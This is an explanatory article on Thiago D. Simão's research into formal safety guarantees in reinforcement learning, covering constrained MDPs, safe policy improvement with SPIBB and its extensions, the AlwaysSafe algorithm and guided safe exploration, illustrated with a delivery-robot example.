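# Formal safety guarantees in Thiago D. Simão's reinforcement learning research

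## What a safety guarantee says in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, without being shown the right action. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behavior to collect more of it. Safe reinforcement learning deals with problems such as agents that may cause accidents while they learn or perform worse than the systems they replace. Researchers in this area try to prove guarantees, which are mathematical statements about how badly an agent can behave.

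Thiago D. Simão, an assistant professor at Eindhoven University of Technology, works on such guarantees. After a master's degree at the University of São Paulo, he completed his doctorate at Delft University of Technology under Matthijs Spaan, with the thesis *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023). He was then a postdoctoral researcher with Nils Jansen at Radboud University in Nijmegen before moving to Eindhoven in October 2023. On his homepage, Simão says he wants to make AI techniques more reliable so that people can use them in real-world applications. Most of the research is joint. For example, Qisong Yang is the first author of the work on WCSAC, a method for limiting the worst outcomes, and on guided exploration, in which an agent trained in a controlled environment helps a new one explore safely.

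### Learning by trial and error

For example, a robot might have to carry parcels from the mail room of an office building to a desk at the far end. It can cross the lobby, which takes two minutes, or use a back corridor, which takes six. A delivery earns 10 points minus one for each minute it takes, so the lobby route earns 8 points and the corridor route earns 4. The robot knows none of this at the start, so it has to try both routes.

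A classical procedure, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the points that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each action the agent moves the old estimate a little towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received and s′ the new situation. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, the discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate η sets how far each update moves the estimate. If a whole trip counts as one action, nothing comes after it. With an estimate of 6 for the lobby, an η of 0.1 and a trip that brings 8, the new estimate is then 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.2. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it picks one at random, because otherwise it might never discover that a neglected action is better.

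That random pick is harmless in a video game but can do harm in a building full of people. Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, warn that naive exploration of this kind may also need far too many interactions. The number can run into the millions, as Simão notes in the thesis, and the probability of a collision grows with each one. Engineers can train the agent in a simulator first, but even small inaccuracies in the simulator may worsen performance in the real system. Corsi (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describes tasks such as autonomous surgery as settings where even a single error is often unacceptable.

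### The model behind the guarantees

Proofs about an agent require a precise model of its environment, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and rewards R(s, a). The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each state. The return is the total reward collected in one episode, often with later rewards discounted. For the robot, an episode is one delivery. Because chance makes the return vary between episodes under the same policy, the standard aim is to maximize the expected return, which is its probability-weighted average over all possible episodes.

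Even a small building can produce many states. Suppose a state records one of 50 positions, one of 10 battery levels, whether the robot holds a parcel and whether the desk is occupied. There are then 50 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 2,000 states. A tabular method stores a separate entry for every state and action, so it has to learn how the battery drains in each state separately. A factored model treats the state as a list of variables, each depending on only a few others. If the next battery level depends only on the present level and the action, ten entries per action are enough, and battery measurements taken at one end of the building also apply at the other.

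Safety enters through a second signal, the cost, which records unsafe events separately from the reward. Let the robot's cost be the number of seconds it spends within half a meter of a person. A constrained MDP adds this signal and a cost limit d (the thesis writes ĉ), and the agent's problem becomes:

maximize the expected return, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

Subtracting the cost from the reward may be simpler than limiting the average cost, but it works poorly in this example. In the corridor the robot always passes one person, for a cost of 1 second. The lobby is empty nine times out of ten, for a cost of 0, and crowded one time in ten, for a cost of 50 seconds, so its average cost is 5 seconds. The robot cannot see the lobby from the mail room. Let the limit d be 3 seconds. With a penalty of w points per second, the lobby is worth 8 − 5w and the corridor 4 − w. If w is below 1,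 the robot always takes the lobby and exceeds the limit on average, and if w is above 1, it always takes the corridor and leaves most of the allowance unused.

A better solution to the constrained problem is for the robot to flip a fair coin between the two routes. Its expected cost is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, exactly the limit, and its expected return is 6. Simão works through a six-state example with the same structure, where the best policy takes the costly action just often enough to reach the limit. A designer who wanted the same result from a penalty would have to know the crowding rate in advance, and even at w = 1 the two routes only tie.

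### A limit on the average and a limit on every trip

Over 100 trips the coin-flipping robot can expect the following.

| Trip | Number in 100 | Cost of each (seconds) | Total cost (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Lobby, empty | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Lobby, crowded | 5 | 50 | 250 |

The total is 300 seconds, or an average of 3 per trip. This policy therefore satisfies the statement "the expected cost is within the limit", but not "no episode goes above the limit", because one trip in twenty reaches almost seventeen times the limit. Only the policy that always takes the corridor satisfies the second statement, and its return is 4 instead of 6.

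An intermediate guarantee could limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds d. The coin-flipping robot would just meet a 5% limit. Another could limit the Conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes, which is 50 seconds here for α = 0.05.

The constraints in the thesis always limit the expected cost, and Simão calls them soft budget constraints. He considers a policy unsafe if its expected cost is above the limit. So when he proves that an agent never violates its constraints during training, he proves that the average cost of each policy it uses stays within the limit. A single episode may still exceed it. How much this matters depends on what the cost measures. Controlling the average is probably right for wheel wear, which adds up over many trips, but few people would accept an injury on one trip because the average was low.

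### Chance and ignorance

The calculation so far assumed that the robot knows how often the lobby is crowded. A learning agent has to estimate this, and Badings and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the world. A car that accelerates repeatedly with the same force will not reach exactly the same speed each time, and in practice further study cannot remove the variation. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data would reduce. If an engineer knows only that a car weighs between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, weighing it more accurately helps. Until then, they argue, the engineer has no reason to treat any weight in that range as more likely than another.

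The two often occur together, as when transitions are random and the agent knows only a range for each probability. An uncertainty set expresses this by including every model consistent with the data so far. It is built to contain the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the failure probability.

Suppose the robot has crossed the lobby 50 times and met a crowd on 5 of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true value, gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) for n observations. With δ = 0.05 and n = 50, the margin is 0.19, so the true crowding rate could be anything from 0 to 0.29. A robot that plans for the worst model in this set must assume an average lobby cost of about 14.6 seconds, so it can use the lobby on only 15% of its trips. After 5,000 crossings and 500 crowds, the margin is 0.02. The robot can now use the lobby on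 40% of trips, and its expected return rises from 4.6 to 5.6. With perfect knowledge, the robot would still find the lobby crowded on one crossing in ten, but it could again use the lobby on 50% of trips, for an expected return of 6.

Planning for the worst case thus trades performance for safety, and the loss in performance shrinks as data comes in. The loss may be larger than necessary, since Hoeffding's bound is typically very conservative in practice, according to Badings and colleagues. The bound also requires independent observations from one fixed distribution. If the office moves its lunch hour, 5,000 old crossings may be of little use for estimating the new crowding rate. A realistic model also has thousands of transition probabilities instead of one. A guarantee for the whole model has to divide δ among them, which widens every interval.

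### Five questions to ask of a guarantee

"Safe" can mean several things, so it helps to ask the same questions about each method: what quantity the guarantee bounds, what standard it is measured against, whether it holds during learning or only afterwards, with what probability it holds, and under which assumptions. The first question covers the difference between an average and a single episode.

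The standard can be a fixed number, such as d, or the performance of an existing system. Simão divides his thesis roughly along this line. In the offline setting, the agent learns only from records of past decisions, which were produced by the behavior policy. The goal, called safe policy improvement, is to find a new policy that, with high probability, is no worse than the behavior policy by more than a stated tolerance. In the online setting, the agent acts in the world, and the goal is to respect a cost limit. Simão used the same division in a 2023 workshop talk, *Ensuring the offline reliability and online safety of reinforcement learning agents*.

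A policy can meet one standard without meeting the other. If the building's present robot always crosses the lobby, a new policy that does the same is no worse than the old one, but its average cost of 5 exceeds the limit of 3. A policy that always takes the corridor stays within the limit but is worse than the old one, because it cuts the return from 8 to 4.

It matters when a safety guarantee takes effect, because an agent may violate its constraints while collecting data. The 50 crossings that gave the robot its first estimate had an expected cost of 5 seconds each, so the robot exceeded its limit while learning to stay within it. According to Simão, most agents for constrained MDPs guarantee safety only after the learning phase. That is acceptable if the agent learns in a perfect simulator and the violations hurt nobody. Without such a simulator, the guarantee must also cover every training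 episode, which is the purpose of his AlwaysSafe algorithm. Researchers outside his group also set this requirement. The abstract of a 2025 University of Oxford seminar, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, starts from agents that must be safe during training.

A guarantee's failure probability δ is easy to confuse with the chance of a bad episode. Both are 5% in the example, but they are unrelated. The coin-flipping robot's 5% chance of a 50-second trip is aleatoric and describes the share of episodes with such a trip. The uncertainty set's δ of 5% means that if one repeatedly collected new observations and recomputed the interval, it would miss the true crowding rate at most one time in twenty. When the interval does miss, the robot may exceed its average limit for as long as it relies on that interval. Lowering δ makes a miss less likely but does not directly affect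 crowding.

Simão regards assumptions as unavoidable, since an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings can find out whether an action is dangerous only by taking it. An expert might realistically supply a list of which variables influence which others, a model of only the safety-relevant part of the world, or an initial policy already known to be safe. Each of these assumptions narrows the class of problems to which a theorem applies, and he acknowledges that the safety statements may become invalid where the assumptions fail. For example, a safety proof for the delivery robot that relies on a floor plan no longer applies once someone moves the furniture.

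## Improving on an existing policy with high probability

Write ρ(π) for a policy's expected return in the true environment. For a new policy π, computed from the records of the behavior policy π_b, safe policy improvement (SPI) guarantees:

ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ

The tolerance ζ (zeta) is the largest loss in performance that the guarantee permits. As with an uncertainty set, δ accounts for chance in the records. If the method were repeated many times with new records each time, at most a fraction δ of the new policies would perform worse than the old one by more than ζ.

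The guarantee allows the new policy to be worse than the old one by up to ζ. If a delivery robot earns 8 points per trip and ζ is 0.5, a new policy that earns 7.5 satisfies the guarantee. Ten successive replacements, each compared only with the one before, could lose a total of 5 points per trip, and the chance that at least one of them violates the guarantee could be as high as 10δ. The guarantee also does not bound any cost, so the new robot may drive through crowds more often than the old one if that saves time.

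In 2015, Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh evaluated a candidate policy by reweighting the recorded episodes, giving more weight to those that the candidate was more likely to produce than the behavior policy. This method needs no model of the environment, but its estimates have high variance, and the amount of data required can grow exponentially with episode length. In 2016, Marek Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Yinlam Chow instead looked for the policy with the largest improvement under the worst model in an uncertainty set. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

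*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced SPIBB, a method that gives up the exact optimum for speed. Simão did not take part in that work, but most of his SPI papers build on it.

### Copying the old policy where records are scarce

The obvious way to use the records is unreliable for actions that the behavior policy rarely takes. This method estimates each transition probability by its observed frequency and computes the best policy for the estimated model. If the robot has left through the loading dock only twice and both trips were quick, the dock looks excellent in the estimated model, and the best policy for that model may send the robot there every day. Laroche and colleagues observed this effect in a grid world with only 25 states, where the method sometimes produced catastrophic policies even from very large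 data sets.

SPIBB avoids this in four steps:

1. Count how often each pair of a state and an action occurs in the records.
2. Mark every pair with fewer than N occurrences as uncertain.
3. Estimate the model from the observed frequencies.
4. Find the best policy for that model among those that give every marked pair exactly the probability it has under the behavior policy.

Suppose the robot has left the mail room 1,000 times: 600 times through the lobby, 350 times through the corridor and 50 times through the dock. With N = 100, only the dock is uncertain. If the lobby has a higher estimated value than the corridor, the new policy takes the lobby 95% of the time and the dock 5%. The dock keeps its 5% however good or bad those 50 trips were. If only the lobby had passed the threshold, the policy would stay the same in this state, because SPIBB can only shift probability between actions with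 enough records.

A variant can lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it. It did better than the original in most of the experiments by Laroche and colleagues, but their safety proof does not cover it. They repeated each finite experiment 100,000 times and measured average performance over the worst 1% of runs. On random problems with 50 states and a nearly optimal behavior policy, which is hard to improve safely, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe by this measure.

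### The sample threshold

The proof requires a sufficiently large N. For a chosen tolerance, the threshold is:

N = 32 Vmax² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) · log(2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, Vmax is an upper bound on the absolute value of the expected return, and the logarithm is natural. With 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and a tolerance of one tenth of Vmax, the first factor is 32 / (0.01 × 0.0025) = 1,280,000 and the logarithm is about 24.9. SPIBB therefore needs about 32 million samples of a state-action pair before it can treat that pair as known. With 50 states, it needs about 55 million.

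Most of the logarithm comes from 2^|S|, the number of subsets of the state space. The proof bounds the error in a whole distribution over next states by covering every subset, so the threshold grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. The failure probability δ has much less effect. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only about 3 million samples in the 25-state case, while halving ζ quadruples the total.

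Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, tried to use the threshold on Wet Chicken, a 25-state benchmark in which a boat should stay close to a waterfall without going over it. They allowed a loss of 8, compared with the behavior policy's return of 29.5, and calculated N = 1,832,114, though their stated δ of 0.05 gives about 2.07 million. They left SPIBB out of that test because it would have returned the behavior policy unless it had far more than 10 million observations.

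Researchers therefore set N by hand. Laroche and colleagues used values such as 5, 10 and 20, and Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), chose 10 because it seemed to offer "the best compromise". The theorem still holds for such values, but its bound is too loose to be informative. With N = 10 in the 25-state example, the error term in ζ is about 179 Vmax, while two policies cannot differ by more than 2 Vmax. The evidence that SPIBB is safe on those benchmarks at N = 10 therefore comes from the good results in repeated runs.

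### Getting more out of each record

Simão's first papers on SPI, with Matthijs Spaan, address this need for data. In work presented at the AAAI conference in 2019, they combined SPIBB with factored models. In the 2,000-state building, each battery level occurs in 200 states, and the algorithm can pool the battery records from all of them. It also only has to estimate a distribution over 10 battery levels instead of 2,000 complete states, although the errors for the separate variables add up.

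An expert has to supply the list of dependencies for this. In a second paper, at IJCAI 2019, Simão and Spaan let the algorithm learn these dependencies from the data. That removes a demanding assumption but can introduce errors, because an algorithm that misses a dependency pools records that do not belong together. In *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement for Factored Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024), Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues, including Simão and Spaan, write that a factored model may reduce the number of samples needed by orders of magnitude.

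*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen, Simão and colleagues, 2023) reduces the data needed without requiring knowledge of the structure. It replaces each transition that has many possible outcomes with a chain of yes-or-no questions. Suppose an action leads to states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first question is whether the agent reaches state 1, which has probability 0.4. If it does not, it reaches state 2 with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and failing that, state 3 with probability 0.2/0.3 = 2/3. Otherwise it reaches state 4, whose overall probability is still 0.6 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.1.

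In the resulting two-successor MDP, every step has at most two outcomes, so 2² takes the place of 2^|S|. The chains add intermediate states, up to |S|²|A| states in all, but this number appears only inside the logarithm:

N = 32 Vmax² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) · log(8 |S|² |A|² / δ)

The construction exists only in the proof. A user runs ordinary SPIBB on the ordinary records and enters the smaller N. For the same tolerance and 4 actions, the two formulas give these thresholds:

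| States | SPIBB (million samples per pair) | Two-successor bound (million samples per pair) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 31.9 | 17.4 |
| 50 | 55.0 | 19.2 |
| 100 | 100.2 | 20.9 |
| 2,000 | 1,790 | 28.6 |

Wienhöft and colleagues report that their bound reduces the number of samples required by a factor of 10 at around 100 states, but their formulas give a factor of about 5. They also use the beta distribution to derive a second bound, which is lower still but has no closed formula. Even so, with 100 states the guarantee requires more than 10 million samples per state-action pair, which they call infeasible in practice.

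In their experiments, they again set the SPIBB threshold by hand, computed the ζ it implies, and then computed the smaller thresholds their own bounds allow for the same ζ. They tested these on two benchmarks with 25 states and one with 376, with 1,000 repetitions for each data set size. The new thresholds let the algorithm improve on the behavior policy with less data. In the grid world, the beta version needed about half as much data as SPIBB. However, the shared ζ is far too large at such thresholds to guarantee anything useful.

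### When nobody wrote the old policy down

SPIBB copies the behavior policy, so it has to know it. Hospital records may show what doctors did without containing any rule that they followed. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the policy from the same records: if people chose an action in 30 of 100 visits to a state, its estimated probability is 0.3. They prove that the guarantee survives with a failure probability of δ + 2δ′ and a larger tolerance:

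ζ + (2 Rmax / (1 − γ)) · √((3 |S| |A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / 2n)

Here Rmax is the largest absolute reward, δ′ is the failure probability allowed for the estimate, and n is the number of recorded episodes. The added term shrinks only with more episodes, not with a higher threshold N. One very long episode is no substitute for many, because its later states depend on its earlier ones. With 50 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.05, reducing the term to a tenth of Rmax takes about 49 million episodes. The proof also relies on an informal argument that the correlation between the estimated policy and the records can only help.

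In the experiments, the method needed far less data. The experiments on a simulated helicopter task used 1,000 generated data sets of each size to measure how often the new policy beat the true behavior policy's average return.

| Method | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPIBB with the true behavior policy | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB with a neural network's estimate of it | 58.2% | 97.3% |
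| Double-DQN, a standard method without a safety mechanism | 0.1% | 7.6% |

The drop to 58% shows how much a poor estimate matters when data is scarce. The theorem does not apply to these results because it assumes finitely many states, and the helicopter's position and velocity are continuous.

The same paper covers Nadjahi and colleagues' Soft-SPIBB algorithm and repeats their claim that it is provably safe. Soft-SPIBB permits small changes even for rarely seen actions, as long as the total change in each state, weighted by uncertainty, stays within a limit. Scholl and colleagues showed that the safety proof fails. The proof assumes that the uncertainty the agent expects at its next step is less than 1/γ times its present uncertainty, where γ is the discount factor. Their counterexample is a state with a single action that leads to one of n final states with equal probability. Each final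 state receives about 1/n of the visits, and uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the visit count, so the average uncertainty in the final states is at least √n times that in the first state. For any γ above about 0.71, two final states are enough to break the assumption. On random benchmark problems with γ above 0.6, they found no case in which the assumption held for every state-action pair.

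Simão's theorem extends an algorithm's existing guarantee to the case where the behavior policy is estimated, so it applies to SPIBB but not to Soft-SPIBB, which has no valid guarantee. Scholl and colleagues repaired Soft-SPIBB by also requiring that the new policy's performance, as estimated from the recorded returns, be no worse than the old one's. On Wet Chicken with a million recorded steps, a version with a tighter error bound averaged 35.4 over the worst 1% of runs, compared with 29.5 for the behavior policy and a guaranteed minimum of 21.5. With 5,000 steps it reached 29.6, almost no improvement. The best-performing SPIBB algorithm in their main comparison was a variant with no proven guarantee.

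### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Every method so far assumes that the agent observes the complete state, but the delivery robot cannot see the lobby from the mail room. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only observations, and an optimal policy may have to remember all of them. *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers* (Simão, Suilen and Jansen, 2023) assumes that a limited memory is enough. Every history of more than k observations must be equivalent to some history of at most k observations, meaning that both have the same expected rewards and the same probabilities for what follows.

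The behavior policy is then a finite-state controller, which has a fixed set of memory nodes, a rule for choosing actions and a rule for moving between nodes. For the robot, one node could record that the lobby was crowded on the last trip. SPIBB treats each combination of memory node and current observation as a state and can count how often each action occurs there. The new controller keeps the old nodes and memory rule and changes only the action probabilities. The robot can therefore make better use of what it already remembers, but it cannot start remembering new kinds of information, such as the time of day.

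Controllers with more memory need more data. A controller that distinguishes all histories of up to three observations, with five possible observations, has up to 6³ = 216 nodes, which gives 1,080 combinations of node and observation to count. Simão, Suilen and Jansen use the special structure of these models to derive a tighter bound than SPIBB's. They report reliable improvements on three standard problems, including some where finite memory is not sufficient. In those cases the assumption behind the proof fails, so the only support is experimental.

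### Larger problems

SPIBB also takes too long to compute when there are very many states, because it works out a policy for every state in advance. *Scalable Safe Policy Improvement via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Castellini, Bianchi and colleagues, 2023), which Simão co-authored, introduces MCTS-SPIBB, an algorithm that computes the policy only for states the agent visits. It simulates many possible futures from the current state in the estimated model and concentrates on the actions that have done well so far, while respecting SPIBB's restriction on uncertain pairs. On three standard benchmark domains, MCTS-SPIBB handled significantly larger problems than SPIBB.

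Castellini and colleagues prove that the resulting policy converges to the SPIBB policy as the number of simulations grows. A robot that has to move within a second can run only a limited number of simulations, and convergence in the limit does not bound how far its choice will be from SPIBB's. The tolerance ζ does not account for that difference. The search also does not supply missing data, so in a larger problem the same records cover a smaller share of the state-action pairs and the agent copies the behavior policy more often.

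The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents, so ten robots with four actions each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint actions. Bianchi, Zorzi and colleagues deal with this by splitting both the transition model and the value estimate into parts that involve only a few agents. They tested the method on a multi-agent version of SysAdmin, a computer network maintenance benchmark, and on deliveries by several drones. These domains were too large for earlier SPI methods. A 2025 journal article by the same group, *Scaling Safe Policy Improvement*, adds SDP-SPIBB, which speeds up SPIBB's dynamic programming instead of replacing it with a search. Both algorithms scaled better in experiments in four domains.

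These methods still depend on counting, but an agent that sees camera images rarely encounters the same state twice. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, consider tabular SPI unsuitable for such problems because it requires the records to cover all states and actions. They instead study an agent that keeps collecting data while it learns a world model, a neural network that predicts rewards and next states in a compressed form. They prove that the true improvement is at least the improvement in the world model minus an error term. This term grows with the model's prediction errors, which are measured only on the situations that the current policy visits.

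The theorem holds only if no action becomes more than 1/γ times as likely as before. For γ = 0.99, that allows an increase of about 1% per update. The error term can also be large. If episodes last 1,000 steps on average and no action becomes more than 1.005 times as likely as before, the error term is about 299,000 times the prediction errors.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, removes the incentive to exceed the limit, as the widely used method PPO does, but does not strictly enforce it. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored better overall than both PPO and DeepMDP, an earlier method with similar prediction losses. Delgrange and colleagues also tested a variant that learns its policy from trajectories imagined by the world model, which is closer to the theorem's setting. It made progress in several games, but its median score was below those of PPO and DeepMDP.

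## Keeping within a cost limit while learning

The delivery robot exceeded its cost limit d while collecting its first data. Whether a learning agent can avoid this depends on how it explores and what it knows in advance.

### Why optimistic learners exceed the limit

OptCMDP, an algorithm that Yonathan Efroni, Shie Mannor and Matteo Pirotta published in 2020, explores optimistically. Before each episode, it builds an uncertainty set from the data so far. It then chooses a policy for the episode, along with the model in that set that makes the policy look best, using the highest plausible rewards and the lowest plausible costs. An action the agent has rarely tried has a wide interval, so it looks attractive until the agent gathers data to the contrary.

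Optimistic planning works well for discovering rewards but is dangerous for discovering costs. After 50 lobby crossings, the delivery robot's data showed only that the crowding rate was between 0 and 0.29. An optimistic robot plans with a rate of 0, so it assumes the lobby has no cost and takes it on every trip. Its average cost is then 5 seconds, above the limit of 3, until further crossings raise the lower end of the interval.

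Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta proved a bound on the total violation, which is the sum over episodes of how far the policy's expected cost exceeds d. Episodes within the limit count as zero, so they cannot offset unsafe ones. Such a bound still permits violations, especially early on. In *AlwaysSafe*, Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021) consider even a small total unacceptable in safety-critical applications and aim for zero.

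### What AlwaysSafe needs to know

AlwaysSafe relies on an expert to supply an abstract model of everything that affects the cost, with exact costs and transition probabilities. The agent must still learn the rewards and the rest of the dynamics. The abstract model merges states that differ only in ways irrelevant to safety. It may merge two states only if every action has the same cost in both and leads to each merged state with the same probability.

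In a factored model, the expert can start with the variables that the cost depends on and add every variable that influences those, directly or over several steps. Suppose the cost in the 2,000-state office building depends only on the robot's position, because the robot must keep away from the stairs. The abstract model then needs 50 states. If a low battery changes how the robot moves, the model must also include the battery, which brings it to 500 states.

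### An abstract policy, a ground policy and a test

The paper's six-state example shows why the agent needs more than the abstract model. Whatever the agent does in the starting state, it moves to state A with probability p = 0.9 and to state B otherwise. In either state, it can choose an action with cost 1 or an action with cost 0, and then the episode ends. The first action earns 1 point only in A, and the second earns 1 point only in B. The cost limit is 0.1.

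The best policy always takes the free action in B. In A it takes the costly action with probability 0.1/0.9 = 0.111, the most the limit allows. Its expected return is 0.9 × 0.111 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.20.

A and B have the same costs, so the abstract model merges them. A policy that treats them as the same state must take the costly action with probability 0.1 in both. It earns 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Its expected cost is 0.1 for any value of p, so it is safe before the agent has learned anything about p.

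AlwaysSafe computes both the abstract policy and the ground policy from one linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The program's variables represent how often the agent expects to take each action in each state at each time step. The abstract policy comes from the totals for merged states, and the ground policy from the values for the original states. By Theorem 4.1, the abstract policy's expected cost in the real environment is at most d if the abstract model is exact and the uncertainty set contains the true model. This holds because merging states in this way preserves the expected cost, which the program limits to d.

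The ground policy can distinguish A from B, but the program computes it optimistically. If the agent knows only that p lies between 0.8 and 1, the program sets p to 0.8, and the resulting policy takes the costly action in A with probability 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Since p is actually 0.9, the true expected cost is 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.1125, which is above the limit of 0.1.

The algorithm therefore computes the ground policy's highest expected cost over all models in the uncertainty set before using it. The simplest version, the tested policy, uses the ground policy if this maximum is at most d and the abstract policy otherwise. In the example, the maximum is 0.125, reached at p = 1, so the ground policy fails. It will keep failing while any uncertainty about p remains, because optimistic planning always chooses a policy whose expected cost reaches d under the most favorable p and so exceeds d under a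 less favorable one.

To avoid this with the tightened policy, the agent computes the ground policy for a lower limit, tests it again, and lowers the limit further if necessary. If no lower limit works, the agent falls back on the abstract policy and collects more data. With a limit of 0.08, the agent takes the costly action in A with probability 0.1, and the highest possible cost is exactly 0.1. The return is 0.19, which is better than the abstract policy's, and it rises to 0.199 once the agent knows p to within 0.01.

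Theorem 4.4 covers the abstract, tested and tightened policies, the three that AlwaysSafe may use. Given an exact abstract model, their total violation is zero with probability at least 1 − δ. This follows because the uncertainty set contains the true model with that probability, and the agent uses a ground policy only if it is safe for every model in the set. For the result to cover a whole training run, the intervals must be valid in all episodes at once.

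"No violations" here refers to expected cost, as elsewhere in Simão's work on cost limits. Under the optimal policy, about 10% of episodes reach A and take the costly action, and each of these episodes costs 1, ten times the limit. The theorem also does not guarantee good performance. Simão and colleagues only conjecture that an agent using the untested ground policy has bounded regret in reward, and they have only experimental evidence that the tightened policy reaches the optimum.

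### Three small experiments

They tested the algorithm in three environments, with 100 runs in each. The first has three states and two actions, staying and moving. Moving has a cost of 1 and gives a higher reward in some states than in others, and the cost limit is 3 over six steps. The second is the six-state example.

| Policy | Three states | Six states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ground policy without a test | Safe, reaches the optimum | Exceeds the limit |
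| Abstract policy | Safe, below the optimum | Safe, below the optimum |
| Tested policy | Safe, below the optimum | Safe, never switches to the ground policy |
| Tested policy with the limit cut by 10% | Safe, below the optimum | Safe, switches after about 500 episodes, below the optimum |
| Tightened policy | Safe, reaches the optimum | Safe, reaches the optimum |

OptCMDP earned more than the best safe policy in the three-state environment, but only by breaking the limit.

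The third environment is a 4×6 grid with a cliff. Walking near the edge has a cost, and the best policy chooses at random between two longer paths. OptCMDP exceeded the limit for hundreds of episodes. AlwaysSafe stayed within it and also lost less reward while learning, which Simão and colleagues attribute to the cost constraint keeping the agent away from bad actions. The cost in this grid depends on both coordinates, so the abstract model merges no states. AlwaysSafe therefore started with the complete transition model, while OptCMDP had to learn it, which may explain part of the difference.

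For these runs, Simão and colleagues also replaced the intervals that the theorem requires with tighter ones that do not depend on δ, according to the supplement. For a transition probability estimated at 0.9 from 100 visits, the margin is 1/100 + √(0.09/100) = 0.04. That is only a third more than one standard error, and an interval of this width misses the true value nearly one time in five. The results are evidence that the method works well with less caution than the theorem requires, but they do not test the 1 − δ guarantee. The published curves are also averages over the 100 runs, which could hide small violations in single runs.

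### The price of an exact safety model

The main objection to AlwaysSafe is that an expert often knows which variables matter for safety without knowing the exact probabilities. For the delivery robot, AlwaysSafe would need the crowding rate in advance. If the expert put it at 8% instead of 10%, the abstract policy would use the lobby on two thirds of trips and average 3.67 seconds, above the limit of 3. More data would not correct this, because the algorithm never updates the abstract model.

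Simão and colleagues reply that safety must be thoroughly understood before reinforcement learning is deployed. Their example is a robot arm that overheats if it moves too many times in a row, which engineers could describe with a compact model. They also expect the algorithm to remain useful when the model is only partly known, but they leave the effect of an approximate model to future work. The reply is convincing for hazards that come from the machine itself but weaker for those that depend on other people's behavior.

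Computation is another obstacle. The linear program has a variable for every combination of state, action, next state and time step, so it cannot handle continuous sensor readings. With four actions and 15 steps, it has about 35,000 variables for the 24-cell grid and would have 240 million for the 2,000-state building. Computing the tightened policy may also require solving the program several times before one episode.

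### Learning from a safe guide

Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, replace the exact model with a simulator or laboratory where violations do no harm. They first train an agent there, called the guide. The guide observes costs but no rewards, because the real task is not yet known. A second agent, the student, then learns the real task with the guide's help.

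A guide without any reward could satisfy the cost limit by standing still, which would teach the student nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore reward it for the distance it moves at each step and for varied actions.

Their theorem states that any policy that is safe in the practice environment is also safe in the real one, under three assumptions:

1. Both environments have the same actions.
2. The cost limit in practice is no higher than the real one.
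3. A mapping translates real states into practice states without changing the expected cost of any action under any policy.

If the real task adds a goal to a familiar room, for example, the mapping can simply remove the goal from the robot's observations.

The theorem covers the guide if the guide is safe in practice. The guide is trained with SAC-Lagrangian, which raises a penalty on cost when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise, but does not guarantee a safe result with neural networks. The theorem does not cover the student or the mixture of guide and student that acts in the real environment.

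Yang and colleagues tried two rules for the mixture. With linear decay, the probability of using the guide falls at a constant rate during training. With control-switch, the student starts each episode, and the guide takes over from the first unsafe event until the episode ends. The student also receives a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would probably choose. The weight of this bonus is the same penalty weight that rises when the student is unsafe, so a student that has become safe need not imitate the guide.

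Control-switch hands control to the guide only after a cost has occurred. If an event costs 1, the student has already incurred that cost by then, and even a guide that is safe from every state may incur up to d more. The student may also have put the robot in a situation the guide never encountered in training.

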